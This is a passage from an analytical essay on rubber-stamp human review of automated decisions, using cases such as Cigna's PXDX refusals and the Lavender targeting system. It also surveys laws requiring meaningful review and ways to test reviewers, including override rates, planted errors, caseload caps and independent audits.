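On this view, we would expect organisations to point to the human reviewer whenever somebody criticises the machine, as Cigna, UnitedHealth and the Israeli military all did. But an organisation with careful reviewers would give the same answer, so the replies alone are weak evidence. Whether the answer satisfies people who could stop the practice is more informative. Cigna had used PXDX for years before regulators in three states said they wanted to look more closely, though the regulators may not have known about it until then. The judge in the Cigna case was not satisfied with the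 answer.

Green would put the burden of proof on government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, give evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval. He accepts that better design could improve oversight, for instance by having reviewers reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. But this takes reviewers more time, and an organisation that has chosen the cheapest form of sign-off has no reason to fund it.

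These explanations are compatible with the cost model. Having no signature means losing legitimacy, which adds to *P*. A reviewer who takes the blame reduces *L*, which makes a proper review even harder to justify.

### Do higher stakes bring longer review?

Ideally, reviewers would spend longer on cases where a mistake would do more harm. The table lists the reported review times roughly in order of how much an error could harm the person affected.

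| Decision | Reported time | Cost of an error | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna, PXDX refusal | 1.2 seconds on average | Up to a few hundred dollars | Usually, by resubmission or appeal |
| Cigna, prior authorisation | 4 minutes allotted | Delayed or missed treatment | Partly |
| naviHealth, end of payment | No time per decision; about an hour a week per patient in one case manager's busy weeks | Thousands of dollars, or a setback in recovery | The money is, the harm to health may not be |
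| GMAC, foreclosure affidavit | 5 to 10 minutes by the signer's estimate; 72 seconds averaged over all his documents | Possibly a home | More easily before the sale than after |
| Israeli military, Lavender target | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | The death of the man and possibly his family | No |

The people facing the greatest harm, the targets in Gaza, did not get the longest review. The officer took 20 seconds, a twelfth of the time Cigna allotted to a prior authorisation. These times measure different things, though, since one is an average from a spreadsheet, another is an allotment set by managers, and two come from people describing their own work. The Israeli check was also one step in a longer process.

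Comparisons within one organisation are more reliable. Cigna allotted 200 times as long to a prior authorisation as its doctors reportedly spent on a PXDX refusal. That gap is consistent with the difference in stakes, because refusing a treatment in advance can stop a patient from getting it. Stakes don't explain why the Israeli military gave junior suspects a shorter check than senior commanders, since a mistaken identification kills an innocent man in either case. The officer who defended the shorter check was weighing the value of the target rather than the harm a mistake would do.

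The cost model predicts this pattern, because harm to other people affects the review only to the extent that the organisation bears the cost of that harm. Irreversible harm may even cost the organisation less, because someone killed by mistake can't appeal, while a patient who has lost money can appeal and make work for the insurer.

An organisation can spend longer reviewing high-stakes decisions when a rule makes the stakes matter to it. For example, American strikes expected to kill 15 civilians needed a senior general's permission.

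### Is high-stakes delegation slow?

The cost model suggests that organisations can hand decisions to software cheaply by still requiring a person's signature. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing products and from people and organisations adopting them. Methods can improve quickly while adoption takes decades.

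Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence includes a list of about 50 applications that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice and child protection. Most used simple statistical models that are decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. They think safety is a major reason, because a complex model is difficult to test for every situation in which it will be used.

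Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer in testing but was no help in warning a doctor who had not yet noticed the illness. Regulation also slows adoption, for example through the EU's AI Act and US supervision of medical devices. They therefore expect adoption in high-stakes work to remain slow. oliviahelens criticises their essay in *AI is Not Normal Technology* but accepts their point about safety-critical fields.

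Nominal review lets an organisation delegate decisions to software without declaring it. Doctors officially made every PXDX decision, so Cigna could have plausibly answered no if a survey had asked whether software refused claims on medical grounds. An organisation may also skip slow testing and approval if its software officially only assists people. According to Abraham, Lavender went from being an aid to being used almost automatically in about two weeks.

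Organisations can delegate important decisions quickly even while advanced AI spreads slowly, because they don't need a complex method to hand over a decision. PXDX compares billing codes with a list, and GMAC used outside lawyers, clerks and a name stamp. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this. They write that applications for making decisions about individuals "have proliferated", while the more complex methods have been slow to arrive, and their evidence mostly concerns how fast advanced AI spreads.

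Lavender is a harder case for them, since it reportedly used machine learning to score most of Gaza's population. They could reply that the limits they describe come largely from regulation, and that the military did not need a civilian regulator's approval to use Lavender in a war.

They could also object to the choice of cases. Cigna, naviHealth and Lavender are well known because they caused scandals, and the organisations dispute what happened in all three. Journalists rarely write about reviewers who read their files properly. If 1,000 organisations require human sign-off, the same three scandals could appear whether three of them neglect it or 900 do. The lawsuits that followed may even be examples of institutions slowing delegation.

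This objection holds for the three cases, but it applies less to two broader investigations. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies chose the 14 mortgage servicers for their size, since together they covered more than two thirds of the market. The agencies found that most had sped up the signing of affidavits without making sure that signers had checked the contents. In its review of recruitment tools, the ICO found that most of the employers wrongly thought the tools only supported human decisions.

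Neither group was a random sample. The bank regulators began their examinations after the scandal became public, during a surge in foreclosures that had left servicers short of staff, and the British review covered only recruitment. The findings make it likely that nominal review is common where cases arrive faster than staff can read them, but they provide little evidence about organisations with lighter workloads.

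## Legal tests of whether review is real

Courts and regulators have to work out whether the person who signed a decision also reviewed it, and the consequences differ between laws. American health insurance rules often require a qualified person to decide, so an insurer whose reviewer checks nothing breaks such a rule. European data protection law restricts decisions made by machines alone, and those restrictions apply if the reviewer checked nothing, because the machine then made the decision.

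### Decisions made "solely" by machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The organisation must then normally let the person contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

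Read literally, Article 22 would not apply to a decision once a person had signed it, and Green objects to laws of this type for that reason. European regulators rejected that reading in guidelines finalised in 2018. Under those guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

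In Britain, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) sets a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of British data protection law that covers the police, now has the same test for decisions with adverse effects.

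The 2025 Act also replaced the general ban on solely automated decisions with a more permissive system from 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations may make most such decisions if they tell people about them and let them respond, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the regulator describing the new system as "a right of challenge with safeguards".

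In the cost model, an organisation keeps an empty sign-off to avoid the penalty for having none. The British change lowers that penalty, because an employer can now admit that software rejects applicants and offer them the safeguards. In the EU, the same admission could make the rejections unlawful. Britain may therefore have fewer pretend reviews, but applicants rejected without human review must know to ask for one afterwards.

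### Who signs

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision.

Among later state laws, Nebraska's forbids insurers to use an algorithm as the sole basis for such a refusal, while Texas's forbids using an automated system to make one "wholly or partly". Since mid-2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

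Who signed a refusal is easy to check, but a signature is weak evidence of review. Licensed doctors signed Cigna's PXDX refusals, so a rule requiring only a doctor's signature would not have prevented them. The judge in that case would not accept a doctor who merely "pushes the button", but another court might read a similar rule more literally. Arizona's requirement of individual review leaves less room to accept a mere signature, since a doctor who signs 50 refusals at once has hardly reviewed each one.

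State laws also do not apply to many patients' coverage. Federal law generally exempts employers' self-funded health plans from state insurance rules, and Medicare Advantage has its own federal rules. The Medicare Advantage rules require a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise to review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

Medicare's WISeR pilot also leaves refusals to licensed clinicians, but CMS pays the contractors that employ or hire them a share of the spending their reviews prevent. CMS adjusts the payment for quality, and a doctor may resubmit a refused request any number of times, but a contractor can still earn more when its clinician refuses.

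### What the reviewer saw

Senate Bill 1120 also requires the reviewer to consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. Medicare Advantage insurers have had similar duties since 2024. In February 2024, CMS told them that an algorithm may assist with a decision, but that a predicted length of stay alone cannot justify ending payment.

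Former Cigna employees said the doctors who signed PXDX refusals saw no patient records. If that is right and Cigna still works this way, the process would be hard to reconcile with Senate Bill 1120 for the plans the bill covers.

Colorado has a broader law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers jobs, housing, lending, education, insurance, health care and public benefits. It gives people who receive an adverse decision a right to "meaningful human review" as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, inputs and main factors. The reviewer must also consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and not "default to the system output".

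California's new privacy regulations take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes their test of human involvement. A reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If no reviewer meets this test, the business generally has to let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human.

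Colorado's law does not cover tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. Such a tool produces no score, but it can still determine the outcome of a case by leaving out a fact the reviewer needed.

Even a right to human review may not get someone to look at the evidence. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August draft of the rules under this law, gives the example of a shopper who is refused a store credit card. Under the draft, the reviewer can stop after finding that the software worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold.

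That check would catch a software fault but not a bad threshold or a mistake in the shopper's credit history. For PXDX, it would confirm that two codes did not match. The draft requires more in another example, where a tenant loses her lease because software counted rental violations she had been cleared of. The reviewer must consider the proof she has sent.

### Whether the reviewer could disagree

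In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found this involvement not much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the staff had, and the drivers had had no chance to give their side. The court also ordered Ola to explain automated decisions that used drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles.

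*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the Dutch regulator later fined Uber nearly €825 million for fully automated decisions about drivers. Software had suspended accounts it flagged for possible fraud and had permanently closed some with low ratings. The regulator also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers about the automated decisions. Uber is appealing and calls the fine disproportionate. It says people are now involved in these decisions and drivers can challenge them.

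A reviewer may have full authority to disagree and almost never use it. The EU's top court considered a similar situation in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whom a lender had turned down wanted SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on a German court's statement that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because SCHUFA had calculated it.

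The court looked at how lenders used the score in practice as well as who formally made the decision. This makes it harder for lenders to defend themselves by pointing to a loan officer's formal right to disagree. But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that loan officers were careless, because careful officers would also almost always agree with a very accurate score.

The test used by the British regulator, the ICO, concentrates on the reviewer's power. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, involvement must be active and genuine, and the person must be able to change the outcome before it takes effect. This test comes from the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which was still in draft in mid-2026. In an impact assessment, the ICO (2026) found evidence that organisations apply the idea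 of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, to build them so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most biometric identifications of people at a distance, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

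An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the EU's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

These tests don't protect a reviewer who fears for her job, so Colorado's August draft said that upper management must not steer reviewers and that employers must shield them from retaliation. An EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining people for overseeing automated decisions about workers such as Uber's drivers. It also requires a human to make any decision to close a worker's account. A similar rule for insurers would have made it harder for naviHealth to discipline case managers who kept patients beyond the predicted date.

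### Human judgment over the use of force

The AI Act excludes military systems. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (2023 version), requires that weapons with autonomous functions allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires training and controls that operators can readily understand, but it does not define "appropriate", because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

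That flexibility makes sense for a ship's missile defences, where an operator may have seconds. It gives less protection when software proposes whom to kill. The directive governs weapons, and a program like Lavender, which produces a list of names, is not a weapon. If an officer approves a name from the list and a pilot bombs the man's house, a human has formally selected the target, even if the officer checked only the target's sex.

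The laws of war have a stricter test, which binds Israel as well. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Feasibility depends partly on the time available, and the Israeli military probably had time to spend ten minutes on each of Lavender's names. A lawyer could therefore argue that a 20-second check fell short, although the military denies that its analysts skipped an independent examination.

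Agreements between governments can be vaguer still. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment. Without a text, nobody can tell what "involved" means, and the word would cover even the officer who spent 20 seconds on each man. The White House did publish the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

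### Who must prove it

An outsider usually can't see how a reviewer worked. Three people suing Cigna lost their claims about PXDX because they could not show that the process had handled their bills. The organisation has the logs, staffing figures and instructions, so the outcome of a case can depend on which side must produce evidence. In the Uber case, the Dutch court held the gaps in the company's account against it.

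Colorado's law covers software that "materially influences" an important decision, explicitly including software that produces scores or recommendations. The output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome. Under rules that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026, an organisation that sees a score about someone before or during the decision is presumed to have let it influence the result.

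Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes an example from the rules in which a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her own review. She cannot rebut it if she just hires the top name on a ranked list.

If the employer rebuts the presumption, the law does not cover the software's use in that decision. Otherwise, the employer must send rejected applicants an explanation of the software's role within 30 days and handle any requests for human review. The presumption does not make the decision unlawful or show that anyone discriminated.

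The strength of the presumption depends on what counts as a minor factor. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions in August. Under the first, a factor was minor only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second, a factor could be minor if independent information played a significantly larger role. The department chose the second, which gives the hiring manager a realistic chance of rebutting the presumption even if the score somewhat influenced her.

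Businesses still objected to the presumption, which in October applied only when the decision was consistent with the software's output. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written that month for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that this confused correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer might reach the same answer independently. He also thought it would weaken the incentive to carry out human review at all.

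Crenshaw is right that agreement is poor evidence of influence. If software is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it in 95 cases out of 100 and a reviewer who checks nothing agrees in all 100, so one instance of agreement hardly distinguishes them. But the presumption only determines who must bring better evidence, which a careful employer should have. If proving a real review exempts an employer from the law's other duties, the employer also has a reason to carry one out, unless keeping the records costs more than complying with those duties.

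The department appears to have answered the objection by broadening the presumption. In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, seeing the score is enough, and a decision that went against the score counts as evidence for the employer.

Crenshaw also asked the department to exempt software that applies fixed rules set by humans, such as eligibility thresholds and "if-then" cut-offs, because such software exercises no discretion. That exemption would probably cover any tool that works like PXDX. A fixed rule can still be wrong for a particular patient, and because the software can't make an exception, the reviewer's discretion matters more.

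AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, raised the more practical objection that companies would need qualified reviewers, training, access to primary evidence and new records. It feared they would have as little as two months to prepare. They had 43 days between the adoption of the rules and the law's starting date.

Companies will face less pressure at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation. According to Staney, a court has also paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. A rejected applicant can't sue under the law, so the presumption would not have helped the Cigna plaintiffs in their lawsuit.

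### How long the review took

None of these rules sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. Several do set a deadline for the answer.

| Rule | Time the reviewer must have | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU and British data protection law | Not specified | Usually one month after a request |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not specified | None |
| California, Senate Bill 1120 | Not specified | Five business days before treatment; 72 hours if urgent |
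| Medicare Advantage | Not specified | Seven days for most prior authorisations; 72 hours if urgent |
| WISeR | Not specified | 72 hours for requests through contractors' portals |
| Colorado | "Time reasonably necessary", as evidence against the presumption | 45 days for a human review on request |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Not specified | None |

These deadlines do not prevent rushed reviews, and can encourage them when an organisation is short of staff. The EU's platform work directive comes closest to addressing this. It requires companies to have "sufficient human resources" for oversight, but does not specify a number.

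Colorado's rules are the only ones in the table that mention the reviewer's time. The adopted text lists time, along with authority, expertise and independent analysis of other substantial information, among the evidence that could rebut the presumption. Neither version in the August notice included time.

Suppose a recruiter has eight hours for 400 applications of 500 words each. She has 72 seconds per application, but reading one at an average speed takes about two minutes. She could have read only about 230 of them in full, so the employer would need evidence that a particular applicant's was among those. The August draft required organisations to keep timestamps when they review a decision at someone's request, and similar records of the first decision would help here.

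The meaning of "reasonably necessary" is still very open to dispute. Cigna allotted four minutes to a prior authorisation, and some of its doctors reportedly thought that was too short. A court would have to choose between the company's figure and the doctors', probably with the help of expert witnesses.

### Should the law set a minimum?

The United States has a precedent for a fixed limit in cervical cancer screening. In the 1980s, newspapers reported that laboratory workers had missed cancers because they were checking too many smears. Congress passed a law in 1988, and the federal rules under it allow one person to examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours. That is an average of 4.8 minutes a slide. Supervisors must set lower limits for individuals according to their performance, and laboratories must not use the maximum as a performance target.

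An inspector can enforce this rule by counting slides, without having to prove what the worker was thinking. If the same cap had applied to Cigna's medical directors, a doctor who worked every day in January and February 2022 could have signed at most 5,900 refusals, but the busiest one signed 121,000. A cap also applies equally to competitors, so an insurer that hires enough doctors does not lose business to one that hires too few.

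The strongest reason against setting a single review time is that cases differ, and the Dutch regulator declined to name an ideal time for that reason. A four-minute minimum would waste time on a photograph of a driver and be far too short for a long medical history. The laboratory rule avoids much of this problem because cervical smears are fairly similar.

A legal minimum review time can also become the normal time. If the minimum were four minutes, an insurer that gave every case exactly four could tell a court it had complied, even if its doctors needed ten. The ban on using the slide limit as a target is meant to prevent this, but an employer can pressure staff without announcing a target.

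Reviewers could also fake a minimum time by leaving a file open while doing something else. Experiments with forced delays have had mixed results, which suggests that more time does not always lead to more checking. A daily cap is harder to fake because it limits the number of signatures rather than the time a file stays open. An organisation could get around the cap by spreading the signatures among more people, but for medical decisions it would have to hire more doctors, which is a large part of the cap's purpose.

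More review also costs money and can delay care. By the earlier estimate, four minutes on each PXDX refusal would have cost Cigna about $10 a claim in doctors' time. Lawmakers could limit the cost by applying a cap only to the harmful decision, which is a refusal at an insurer and an approval in a military targeting unit. An insurer that ran out of doctors' time would then have to pay the remaining claims or hire more doctors. It might pay for some useless tests, and premiums could rise.

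A daily cap on sign-offs would not give reviewers information they lack. Limited to 100 refusals a day, the PXDX doctors could still have seen only billing codes. For work as varied as hiring or medical review, Colorado's approach seems better than a single cap, because it makes the organisation show that the reviewer had enough time for the case. A cap suits large volumes of similar decisions, where an inspector can count signatures without arguing over each file.

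## Measuring review and restoring it

Timestamps and signature counts can help an employer prove that a reviewer had enough time, but they don't show whether she would have caught a mistake. The employer has to test its reviewers to find that out.

### Review times and override rates

Review time is easy to measure, because software can log when a reviewer opens a case and when she decides. A short time can prove that reading was impossible, as with the Cigna doctor who signed 121,000 refusals in two months. But the reviewer may also have left the file open over lunch, so a long time is weak evidence that she read it. Changes in review time are also hard to interpret. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of people checking an AI agent's work, found that a new display helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect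 on their accuracy.

The override rate is the share of machine proposals that reviewers change. If *q* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *D* the detection rate and *f* the share of sound proposals that reviewers wrongly change, then

$$O = qD + (1 - q)f$$

Very different reviews can therefore produce the same override rate. The table shows two invented offices that each handle 10,000 proposals.

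| | Machine's errors | Errors caught | Sound proposals changed | Override rate | Errors that pass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Office A | 100 | 90 | 50 | 1.4% | 10 |
| Office B | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 1.4% | 900 |

Office A has an accurate machine and careful reviewers, while Office B has a poor machine and reviewers who miss nine errors out of ten. A manager who sees only the 1.4% can't tell the two offices apart.

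*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. An operator who never overrides a machine that is known to make mistakes is not reviewing it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high override rate doesn't prove that review is good. If managers set a target for overrides, reviewers could meet it by changing decisions at random. The ICO's *Human review* tells organisations to log the number of overrides and the reasons for each, which makes random changes easier to spot.

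### Planted errors

An organisation can measure the detection rate directly by mixing cases it knows to be wrong into the normal workload. Suppose it plants 200 wrong proposals and reviewers catch 30. The detection rate is 15%, with a margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 0.05$$

The true rate is therefore probably between 10% and 20%. If reviewers caught 3 of 20 planted errors in a smaller test, the measured rate would again be 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%.

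The number of errors that pass also depends on how often the machine is wrong. Out of *N* proposals, it is

$$N \times q \times (1 - D)$$

| Machine's error rate | Wrong proposals in 10,000 | Errors that pass at 15% detection | Range at 10% to 20% detection |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 100 | 85 | 80 to 90 |
| 5% | 500 | 425 | 400 to 450 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 850 | 800 to 900 |

The planted cases don't measure the machine's error rate, so the organisation has to estimate it separately. It should also count how often reviewers object to sound proposals, because a detection rate alone can mislead.

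Planted cases can also show why reviewers miss errors. Cigna could have planted claims whose billing codes did not match but whose medical records clearly justified the test. If Cigna had given some doctors the records and others only more time, it could have found out which change helped them catch more errors.

Refusals reversed on appeal could supply realistic test cases, with the names changed. The organisation must make sure that a planted decision never takes effect. An insurer can do this by holding back the letter, but a military that put an innocent man's name on a real target list would be risking his life. It would have to test its officers in a separate exercise, where they might be more careful than usual.

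In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose using planted errors to test human review at companies that increasingly let AI agents do their research. The companies would report how often staff override flawed proposals on major decisions, such as whether to deploy a new model. As a precedent, they cite American clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples or face sanctions. They warn that such tests probably overstate how often staff catch errors, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

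### False threats at airports

Software tests airport screeners every day by planting a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb in the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) write in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many airports, following EU rules, retrain screeners who catch too few of these images. Those screeners must pass a test before they return to work. At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the planted images.

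The planted images may also improve detection of real threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not, and screeners found the work more engaging. Performance data from American airports are classified, so outsiders can't check how well the system works there.

The same paper reports an experiment in which 81 people searched for two rare letters on a screen. Planted cases raised their detection rate for the real ones from 68.7% to 74.4%. Most of the gain was for the letter the researchers planted more often, where detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter, the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% could have been chance. An insurer that planted only claims with the wrong patient's name might therefore train its doctors to look mainly for wrong names.

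Planted cases also need to look real, because a screener who learns to recognise fakes can score well without being good at finding weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and about a third had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

The finding that feedback makes people less likely to report rare targets comes from experiments in which participants got feedback on every case, which kept confirming that targets were rare. Airport screeners get immediate feedback on planted cases alone, which makes targets seem more common. But in a mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too quick to report one.

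### Caseload caps

If reviewers miss too many planted errors, the organisation can give them fewer cases. Cervical cancer screening provides evidence that time per case affects accuracy. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* cites research on laboratory workers whose time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7. The share of slides they found abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, and false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%.

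Under the rules published by OMB.report, American supervisors set each worker's slide limit by reviewing 10% of the cases the worker has called negative and comparing the worker's other findings with their own. They reassess the limit at least every six months. Draft standards from the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, cap the workload at 80 gynaecological slides a day, or six minutes each over eight hours.

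An insurer could set its cap in a similar way. Suppose its doctors catch 40% of planted errors at four minutes a case, 75% at ten minutes and 78% at fifteen. Ten minutes looks like a sensible allowance, and it limits a doctor to 48 cases in eight hours. At the salary used earlier, each review would cost about $26.

Automation creates pressure to raise such caps. Roberson (2012) asked federal advisers for flexibility because the 100-slide limit predated automated screening. The US Food and Drug Administration has allowed workers using one automated imaging system to screen 200 slides a day. That may be reasonable if the system does half the work, but the organisation should repeat the planted-error test at the new pace before relying on it.

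A longer review can be worth the extra time. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, reports that human checking reduced the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a separate simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. Omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the clinician has to notice what is missing.

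### Full review of a random sample

Reviewing a random sample of final decisions in full gives an estimate of how often they are wrong, including those nobody appealed. If independent doctors review 400 refusals in full and find 20 mistakes, the estimated error rate is 5%, give or take about two percentage points. The precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of refusals, so a sample of 400 would do for 10,000 refusals or 300,000.

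At half an hour each, 400 full reviews take 200 hours and cost about $31,000 in doctors' pay. That is twice as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on all 300,000 PXDX refusals, but it costs only about 1% as much as spending four minutes on every claim. At naviHealth, reviewing a sample of the nursing home denials that nobody appealed would show whether few or nearly all of them were wrong.

Sampling corrects only the sampled cases, unless the organisation finds a pattern and reopens other cases that fit it. It also can't replace individual review where the rules require it, as the British draft guidance does.

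*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine. It also suggests that reviewers give a written reason whether they agree or disagree. Approving would then save less time, though reviewers under a time quota might paste the same sentence into every case.

### Sending hard cases to people

An organisation that can't properly review every case can let the software decide the easy ones. How much review this saves depends on how well the software identifies the cases it is likely to get wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

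The two clerks have 14 hours for 400 files, which allows about two minutes per file if they review them all. Reviewing only 39.2% of the files would allow 5.4 minutes per file, and reviewing 29.6% would allow 7.1. The remaining files would get no human review, so a high-confidence machine error among them could be caught only if the clerks also checked a random sample of those files.

Someone also has to decide which cases count as hard. An insurer could send doctors either its doubtful refusals or its doubtful approvals, and sending the approvals would save it more money. EviCore's "dial" shows how much can depend on one threshold.

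### Judging before seeing the proposal

Reviewers can record their own answer before they see the machine's, as Green also suggests. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that such methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. But three methods meant to force people to think failed to reduce bias among 373 participants judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those who disliked effortful thinking.

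*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's results, and a third settled disagreements. If they cleared a woman whom the software had flagged for more tests, senior radiologists checked her mammogram again with the suspicious areas marked. The software could therefore draw attention to a missed cancer without influencing the first readings.

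This takes more time and can annoy reviewers. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which the methods that best reduced over-reliance were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome.

A short pause requires fewer resources. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants who said they trusted the AI highly had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation. They over-relied on it less often, and their decisions became more accurate. Delays have failed in other experiments, so an organisation should test a pause on its own reviewers.

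Because the PXDX doctors saw only mismatched claims, Cigna could not have hidden the software's decision from them without mixing in claims that the software had marked for payment.

### Independent audit

Managers may not want to find the errors their reviewers miss, so an outside auditor could choose the random sample, write the planted cases and keep the answers secret. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that tests of oversight should also cover whether the organisation protects reviewers who exercise independent judgment. An auditor could check this by comparing performance ratings between staff who often disagree with the machine and staff who rarely do.

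Audits cost money and give outsiders access to private records, but they are less useful when that access is limited. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment of AI companies' research so far, redactions covered most of the decisive evidence. A planned check of how much computing power went to safety work was dropped partway through. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may also hesitate to fail it, which is a reason for a regulator to appoint the auditor.

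### Dropping individual review openly

Sometimes the better choice is to admit that a machine makes the decision. Poor review can even do more harm than good. If reviewers' changes are final and all mistakes are equally serious, review improves accuracy only when

$$qD > (1 - q)f$$

In the earlier example with a 5% error rate, reviewers who catch 15% of errors fix 75 of 10,000 decisions. If they also wrongly change more than 75 of the 9,500 correct decisions, or about 0.8%, their review adds more errors than it removes.

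The strongest evidence that automation can safely replace some human checking comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In AI-supported screening, software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

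| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
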